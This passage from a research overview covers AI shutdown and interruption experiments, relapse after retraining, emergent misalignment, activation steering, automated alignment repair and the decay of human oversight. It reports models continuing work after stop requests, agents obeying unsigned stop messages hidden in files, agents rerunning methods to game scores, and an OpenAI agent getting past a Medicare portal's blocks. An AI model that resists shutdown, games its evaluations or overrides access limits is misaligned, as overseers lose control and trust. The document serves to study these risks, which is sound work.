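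Palisade's own follow-up was less reassuring, because some resistance remained after its researchers also clarified the instructions. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's new prompts in its own version of the test, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. Both sets of prompts greatly increased compliance, which is evidence against a strong and consistent drive to survive. But only one of the two teams that tried to write a clear instruction eliminated the resistance, so an overseer can't assume that an instruction is clear enough until somebody has tested it. Google DeepMind's thousand compliant runs out of a thousand are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% in that test, and it doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

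In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is following exactly the reasoning that worries people, whether or not it values its own survival. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction for every case. A member of the team replied that following instructions and wanting to finish a particular task are enough to explain the results. Both expect a model to have a reason to continue when its task is unfinished, as is usually the case for an agent with a long job.

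The models may also have suspected a trick. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about real jobs, where an agent may have less reason to suspect a puzzle.

### Adding a stop request to a recorded job

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tests how models respond to stop requests during ordinary work. Each test cuts off the record of an agent's job at some point, adds a stop request and records the model's response. The jobs came from three collections, with 50 from each: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and a coding agent). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions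 in each job, there were 63,000 tests.

The agents could also check who had sent the request. A controller signed each request with a secret cryptographic key, and each agent's instructions contained a fingerprint of the matching public key. An agent could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask the controller to check the signature.

Under this protocol, the overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any collection, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Its rate there ranged from 2.3% when the message said the task had been cancelled to 27.5% when the message announced an emergency elsewhere.

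Some models found reasons to continue that the senders can't have expected. When a message said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi K3 planned in one run to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a job to 1.2% in the last, and agents more often explained that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it fell from 4.0% to 1.9%, largely because Qwen became less suspicious of the messages. SWE-chat had no clear trend. The agents' own explanations may be no more accurate than the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings.

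Agents sometimes checked a request's signature, received the controller's confirmation that it was genuine, and still didn't comply. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat. This doesn't show that checking makes agents less obedient, because they checked the signature in 74% of all the SWE-chat tests, so most failures would follow a check even if checking had no effect. Qwen failed to comply in 5.4% of the cases where it had received confirmation and in 12.3% of the others, but this difference doesn't show that checking helped, since the agents chose when to check.

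Some failures were more like mistakes than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses to which the researchers could assign a reason, the agent accepted the order but selected "postpone" instead of "stop". But in the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents just issued another command without postponing or refusing, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

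### Verified requests and planted ones

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without signatures, so that requests arrived as plain text from an unknown sender. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 23.0% without the protocol and 0% with it. Much of that fall is real, but the two figures count different things. Without the protocol, the researchers counted every reply that didn't register a stop as non-compliant, whereas with it they put replies that registered no decision and did no further work in a separate category. A fairer measure is the rate of stops registered by the controller, which rose from 77.0% to 93.9% with the protocol.

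The same recount changes the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under the protocol, its non-compliance seems to rise only slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%, but its registered stops fall from 93.3% to 71.5%. Some of the missing stops may be replies that broke the stricter format rules. Even so, if an operator's software were waiting for a correctly formatted reply, the agent would not have stopped.

Biyani and colleagues then hid unsigned stop requests in files and database results that the agents read while working. An agent should ignore such a message, because anybody who can edit the file could have written it. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results for all seven models, with 32 planted requests for each.

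| Model | Registered stops, unsigned requests | Registered stops, signed requests | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 99.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 98.8% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.3% | 71.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.7% | 99.4% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 77.0% | 93.9% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 94.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52.5% | 73.9% | 0 of 32 |

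The models that stopped most readily for genuine but unsigned stop requests mostly obeyed more of the planted ones as well, except DeepSeek. Like James's veteran, an agent that obeys any stop request will obey one from a stranger. Somebody could use this to halt a security agent just before an attack.

A signature should solve this, because an agent could then obey signed requests and ignore the rest. But the experiment doesn't show whether agents that can check signatures would ignore forgeries, because the researchers tested planted requests only without the protocol. The sample was also small, so even Qwen, which obeyed none of the 32 planted requests, could plausibly obey as many as 9% of them in general.

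The tests replayed recorded histories and blocked any further commands, so they measured what a model would do next after reading a request, not whether anybody could stop a live agent with programs running. A model could choose "stop" without having to shut anything down. The agents also had no chance to prevent the request from being sent, so a model that would have done so could still get a perfect score. Two other language models rated the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be tests, with average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. SWE-chat scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, so the low rates of non-compliance on SWE-chat are somewhat better evidence about ordinary work.

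### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A user may also want to interrupt a long stretch of reasoning, either to get an answer sooner or to correct the question. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using mathematics and programming problems and mainly open-weight models. They recorded a model's full reasoning, cut it at points from 10% to 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

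In one version, the researchers closed the reasoning section to make the model answer at once. Answers were generally better when the interruption came later. But after early interruptions on hard problems, the answers were up to ten times as long as usual, because the models went on reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks they did so in code comments, even when the researchers had already begun the code for them. Closing the reasoning section therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stops reasoning; to stop the computing, the software has to stop generating tokens.

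When asked to hurry, most of the models finished sooner, but on harder problems some gave up reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. An overseer who wants a careful partial answer may do better to wait a little than to tell the model to hurry.

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with a correction needed for the right answer, such as a changed number in the question. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original version, although the system prompt had told them to expect updates. The researchers then added a few sentences, written as the model's own reasoning, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the easier mathematics tests and reduced it on harder ones.

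Those sentences gave the model no evidence, since nothing had been verified. They worked because the model continued from text that looked like its own reasoning. Similarly, writing the first few words for a model helped it follow Van Deventer and colleagues' style instructions. Anyone who can insert such text could make a false correction equally convincing. A signature check by separate software is safer, because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is.

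Wu and colleagues tested single problems without tools and leave longer agent tasks to later work. Their results still give an overseer a reason to check what a system does after an interruption, as well as whether the interruption took effect. An agent that pauses, accepts a correction and then resumes its old plan would pass a test that only checks whether it stops, but it would still do the wrong thing.

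### Asking first and cutting off second

An overseer can combine a request to stop with a forced halt. The software sends a signed request, withdraws the agent's permission to make changes outside a scratch folder, and gives it 30 seconds to record its progress. It then ends the process and everything the process started, regardless of the agent's reply. If the request fails 6% of the time and the halt fails 1% of the time, both fail in 6 stops out of 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. They won't be independent if both signals depend on a server that goes down. If an agent could do irreversible damage in 30 seconds, the halt should come first.

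How reliably and quickly a particular system stops has to be measured in drills. The tester starts a harmless copy of a real job and tries to stop it at random moments, including in the middle of a long command and after the agent has launched other programs. The tester records whether the agent complied, how long the halt took, whether anything was still running a minute later and whether the old access keys still worked. The slowest halt matters more than the average one because it determines how much an agent could still do after someone tries to stop it. Some drills should include an unsigned stop request hidden in a file, to test whether a stranger could stop the job.

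## Changing a trained response by retraining or internal edits

Stopping an agent from deleting a folder does not change its weights, so the same cue can set off the same response in the next job. A trained response has no file of its own, so an operator cannot delete it the way they could delete one of Weber and Taneja's scripts. To change the response, a developer can train the model further, shift its internal activity while it runs, or edit its weights directly. These methods differ in how long the change lasts, how narrowly it applies and what else it alters.

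### What extinction leaves behind

Psychologists weaken a learned response by extinction, which means repeatedly presenting the cue without the outcome that used to follow it. For example, a rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone freezes when it hears the tone. After enough tones without shocks, it stops freezing. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of such learning, treats extinction as unlearning, in which the link between tone and shock weakens until it is gone.

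Most researchers now reject that idea because extinguished responses come back. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes three ways this happens, citing a review by the psychologist Mark Bouton. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns simply because time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives a shock without the tone. In renewal, it returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response.

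Bouton concluded that extinction creates a second memory that the tone is safe, and that this memory competes with the first. The second memory seems to depend more on the setting than the first does. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that fear learned in one place and extinguished in another can return when the animal is back where it learned the fear, or in a third place it has never seen. Researchers have found this effect, called renewal, in people, rodents and pigeons, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*.

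If the old learning survives, it may be easier to change the situation than the person. The psychologists Wendy Wood and David Neal argue that familiar settings trigger habits directly, whatever the person currently wants, so removing a cue can work where good intentions fail. Someone who eats biscuits whenever they pass the kitchen counter can put the biscuits in a cupboard, and renaming a folder called "tmp" removes a cue in the same way.

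### Whether trained models relapse

A model with fixed weights can't recover a response just because time has passed. A copy that sits unused for a year will compute exactly what it computed before. The response can return only if the model's context changes or somebody trains the model again.

There is good evidence that training can suppress a response without removing what supports it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only half of them. The networks soon almost stopped producing the omitted expansions, but they could still interpret them. When the earlier part of a sequence used omitted expansions, the networks predicted the rest nearly as well as possible.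 That ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training. A network that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one showed a similar pattern.

The time needed to suppress a response grew in proportion to 1/η, where η is the size of each training step, while the time needed to lose the underlying ability grew in proportion to 1/η². If suppression takes 1,000 steps and losing the ability takes 100,000, making each step a tenth of the size raises those figures to 10,000 and 10 million. Fine-tuning with small steps can therefore change what a model does while leaving nearly all of the underlying ability intact.

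Developers often want a model to keep the underlying ability. A person who gives up swearing still understands swear words, and a model that no longer writes insecure code should still recognise it. A model that keeps an ability won't necessarily use it, so these results alone don't show that it will relapse.

Relearning provides more direct evidence. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared models that had lost a skill with models that had never learned it. In a task using a text notation for molecules, the models that had never learned the skill needed 4 to 11 times as much training text as those relearning it. In chess models, keeping 3% of the relevant training examples during removal cut the later relearning to about a quarter, although only a few models had kept that 3%.

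Later training can revive an old response without targeting it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data could bring back content that developers had removed, and that similarity in sentence structure mattered more than similarity in topic. A developer who checks only the topics in the next training set could miss this risk.

### The argument that models resist alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason for relapse in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. Alignment here means the later training developers use to make a model behave as they intend. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, in which a token the model gives probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to encode. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3, so the better the model predicts a text, the shorter the compressed file.

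A model of limited size can't fit all its training data perfectly, and it saves more bits by fitting the larger dataset. Saving 0.1 bits per token on a trillion tokens of pretraining text adds up to 100 billion bits, while saving 1 bit per token on 100 million tokens of alignment examples adds up to only 100 million.

Ji and colleagues then derive that when a small third dataset disturbs the model, the fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the fit to the alignment text worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text, up to a constant factor. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring much further than a stiff one.

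The derivation describes a model that has learned from all the datasets together, but developers train on one dataset after another, and the order can matter a great deal. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

In their first experiment, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the error even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier behaviour.

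In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 desirable examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given a larger number of desirable examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. But training on unsafe answers directly teaches unsafe answers, so the fall doesn't show that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior. Training on neutral data would have tested this better.

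The experiments are a warning to assessors that a large amount of safety training may not make a model hard to change back. They are weaker evidence for the spring-like law.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Human habits are mostly responses to particular cues. A programmer who gets into the habit of writing insecure code doesn't usually start recommending fraud as well. The comparison with habit fails here because language models trained to write insecure code sometimes do something close to that.

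In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, although no training example did either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for flawed code for educational purposes, so the flaws alone don't seem to explain it.

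Other narrow training has the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. On questions outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

Lower rates of misalignment should be interpreted more cautiously. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, describes models that learned unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences from data with nothing malicious in it. By the usual criteria, 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers were misaligned, similar to the 4.01% that an earlier study reported after training on flawed code. Some small effects may therefore come from narrow training on any unusual data, rather than from harmful content.

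#### Characters or similarity

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning. The most influential one normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

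On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character is more likely to write secretly flawed code, so when the model is trained on such code, strengthening that character reduces the training error and also strengthens the character's other behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the pretraining documents most closely linked to such features included stories about villains and domination.

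In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that this explanation attributes too much to characters. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation is probably somewhat overstated, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the layer that worked best. They also found that rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning bad advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

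The two explanations may be compatible. Training could strengthen a malicious character, while similarity to the training data determines when it appears. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that the model trained on flawed code misbehaved differently from those trained on bad advice. If similarity matters this much, the effect still depends on cues, though much broader ones than the folder name or doorstep that sets off an ordinary habit.

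### How well repairs hold

Emergent misalignment can look surprisingly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 small steps, using somewhat more than 100 examples, and the misalignment fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the one trained on secure code.

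In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice to see whether a repair would last. Just 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and later bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Without that check, a developer would have concluded that the model was now resistant to bad advice.

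In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on flawed code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they could still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training. This is very close to renewal, because the bad behaviour was learned around code, corrected in ordinary conversation, and returned around code.

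Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. In one experiment, 20% of the training recipes were for poisoned fish, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned from a mixture containing 20% flawed code. It gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the Python format and to almost none without it.

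Dubiński and colleagues also tested the educational version of the flawed code, which Betley's team had used as a harmless comparison. After training on it, GPT-4.1 misbehaved when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The original tests missed this because their questions didn't mention one.

### Shifting a model's internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activity *h* with

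*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is a direction associated with some trait and α sets how far to move. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Researchers usually find *v* by comparing contrasting examples. Suppose the activity is just two numbers. Two flattering replies give (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2), and two candid replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The difference between these averages, (2, 1), is *v*. If a new reply's activity is (2.5, 1.5), setting α to −0.5 moves it to (1.5, 1). This brings the first number two-thirds of the way back to the candid average and the second all the way.

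Persona vectors apply this method to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can now derive such a vector from a written description of the trait. A developer can then use the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

Steering takes effect at once and ends as soon as the software stops adding the vector. This makes it easy to undo, but anyone who runs the model without that software gets the old behaviour back. Steering also applies whether or not the trait matters at that point in the reply. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited α to values at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

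#### Steering against plain prompting

A written instruction takes much less work to produce than a steering vector, and may work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two small Gemma models, using sets of 500 concepts. Each method had to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

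The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is lower when the scores are uneven. A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2), or 1.5. A fluent reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the request gets 0. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering method, designed by the researchers themselves, was competitive with these two. Steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than using a simple difference between averages. That difference was also among the best methods for detecting a concept, so a direction that is good for monitoring may still be poor for control.

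*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply that also used a Gemma model, disputes the result about sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. *AxBench* also tested how well methods add a subject to a model's output, which is easier than suppressing a trained response that an instruction has already failed to stop. Steering may still help there because it doesn't rely on the model following written instructions. But in the tool-use tests by Cai and colleagues, one method that edited internal activity slightly improved the first decision and made the follow-up worse.

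A vector may also fail on a related problem. When Li and colleagues took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on flawed code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the medical model's misalignment increased. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced it, so an overseer shouldn't assume that one "misalignment vector" will work for every model.

### Editing the weights directly

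A developer can make steering permanent by editing the model's weights. If a layer computes *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is its input and *W* and *b* are weights, adding α*v* to *b* shifts every output just as steering would. The change is saved with the model and needs no extra software.

Other edits aim at particular inputs. A simple one changes *W* so that the output becomes

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + (*k*·*x*)*u*,

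where *k* represents the input that the developer wants to affect and *u* is the change to its output. If *k* is (1, 0), an input of (1, 0) gets the whole change and an input of (0, 1) gets none. An input of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it, whether or not the developer meant to affect it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a more elaborate edit of this kind to alter single facts, such as the city where a model places the Eiffel Tower. A fact is a much neater target than a tendency to delete failing tests, which may depend on many layers and show itself in many ways.

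| | Further training | Activation steering | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until later training changes it, though old cues may revive the response | While the software applies it | Until later training changes it |
| How precise it is | Depends on the examples, and can spread far beyond them | Shifts all the activity to which the software applies it | Also affects inputs that overlap with the target |
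| What may go wrong | Lost abilities, or changes in unrelated conduct | Incoherent text, or a vector that suits a different fault | Altered answers to related questions |
| How to undo it | Restore the earlier weights | Turn it off | Restore the earlier weights |

Steering is suitable as a temporary measure or as a way to test what a feature does. Training is usually better for a complex response that has to change in many situations, if the developer has examples from them. A direct edit makes most sense when the target is narrow and a tester can list the nearby cases that should stay the same. Customers who use a model only through its maker's service can't make internal changes, and may have to rely on instructions, permissions or whatever fine-tuning the maker offers.

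### Automated repair of ten failures

Choosing the training method and examples takes skilled people a long time, so developers have begun to automate it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and cheating on a goal.

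Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, and saw how the result scored on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the possible improvement achieved, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 scored 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

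The leading method for every failure also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failure in almost all the simulated conversations. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the human researchers could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

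Side effects were harder to rule out. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten repairs still passed the researchers' check, which rejected a method only if the loss was clear despite sampling error, usually a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. But an operator who depends on precise instructions might well refuse a model that has become 10 points worse at following them.

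Chen and colleagues also tried a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 examples. After this training, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. It had already received some alignment training, so its score was not due to those examples alone.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of the reported repairs came from cheating. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection could be a more serious problem. The study is good evidence that agents can find repairs for known faults, but it covered only failures that somebody already knew how to measure, and it didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement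 learning on other tasks.

### Checks after a change

Suppose a developer has retrained a coding agent to stop deleting failing tests. The first check should cover the setting where the agent learned to delete them, the setting where it was retrained, and at least one that resembles neither. If the agent learned the habit while an automatic program scored its work, the tester should recreate that scoring, down to the format of the messages. If the retraining took place in ordinary chat, a clean result there would not show that the habit is gone elsewhere, just as a rat that has lost its fear in one cage may still be afraid in another.

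Standard tests can miss serious faults even when a company looks for them. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution because of a mistake in its set-up.

The tester should also compare the agent before and after the change on work unrelated to tests. The comparison should cover conduct as well as abilities, since training on flawed code affected answers about medicine and history. Small samples can hide losses. If an agent succeeds on about 70% of 200 tasks, the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,000 tasks.

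Finally, the developer should put a copy of the repaired agent through the next routine update and repeat all the tests. The update should include data that resembles the old training in form, even if the subject differs. If the agent starts deleting tests again, the developer will have to either include the repair in every later round of training or remove the agent's permission to delete tests.

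## Keeping the human overseer able to intervene

A developer who isn't sure whether a retrained agent will delete failing tests may require a person to approve every deletion. This protects the tests only if the person checks each request, and after several hundred harmless ones they may start approving them out of habit.

### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people become worse at supervising a machine as the machine improves. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

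Taking over requires skills that fade when the operator stops practising them. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. A former expert who has spent years watching may now control the process like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own corrections. People also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

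Knowledge of the process fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the knowledge of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never acquire. Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

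Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install computers because they make decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

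Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The half-hour limit on watching a display where little happens doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because an agent's log is usually full of activity and only the harmful actions are rare. Her argument that skills fade without practice applies more easily. A programmer who has stopped writing billing code will find it harder to recognise a subtle billing error, however carefully they read the log.

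### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two ways people rely too much on machines. Complacency means checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means giving its advice too much weight, so that people miss problems it doesn't flag or follow wrong recommendations.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation. An automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults, and the volunteers had to catch any it missed. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch were much better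 at catching failures.

These results fit the review's conclusion that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency also affects experts, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. A developer who supervises a coding agent while answering email is in much the same position as the volunteers who were steering. Because attention is limited, checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, but it becomes dangerous when the few remaining errors have severe consequences.

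Professional pilots make similar mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. This shows that people don't always use the right information when they have it. The scenarios were built around faults, so we can't infer much from the figure about how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights.

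### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Most did not deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked usually skimmed it. They were more likely to suspect trouble when a job ran unusually long.

The developers did most of their steering before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small ones. One developer sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves when the agent's plan kept showing that it had misunderstood the task. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small jobs made watching the agent seem unnecessary, since a developer could check the result a few minutes later. Correcting an agent halfway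 through could also be frustrating. One developer found that the agent kept going wrong after being corrected, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Planning ahead lets people make decisions at their own pace, which avoids part of Bainbridge's problem. But it leaves a lot to the final review, where the developers used four shortcuts:

- **Trusting the plan:** they assumed the agent had done what its plan said.
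- **Trusting the tests:** they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- **Skimming:** they glanced over summaries and the names of new functions for anything odd.
- **Deferring:** they trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Shortcuts for checking an agent's work save time, but each can miss a particular kind of error. A plan written before the work can't show where the agent later departed from it. Passing tests prove little if the agent deleted the one that failed. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

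Developers adjusted their scrutiny to the job. One read and approved every line of code in software that other people depended on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The study is good evidence that these practices exist, but it can't show how common they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents fairly small tasks. The developers' descriptions of their own checking may also be incomplete, as people's explanations of their own behaviour can be.

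### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, constant approval requests tire people, who stop paying close attention. Because the agent now does the work, they also lose practice at it and understand less of what is happening. They then find mistakes harder to spot and approve more readily.

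Training could make this worse by raising the agent's approval rate without improving its work. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success, training will reinforce whatever tired reviewers tend to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. One interviewed developer spent a surprisingly long time on a small change, something like a font size, because they hadn't written the code. This shows how unfamiliar people can become with their own projects when they use an agent, but unfamiliar code is slow to read even for someone whose skills are intact. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on self-reports and on research into other activities, including essay writing with AI. Neither they nor Dhanorkar and colleagues measured approval rates, review times or missed errors, and the training loop is a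 prediction.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. But experience can help. One developer described learning what an agent usually gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. Someone might get better at predicting an agent's usual mistakes while getting worse at recognising an unusual one. To find out, researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly over months, using both common and unusual errors.

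### Twelve weeks before a warning

Even an alert and skilled overseer can't act on something nobody has told them about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

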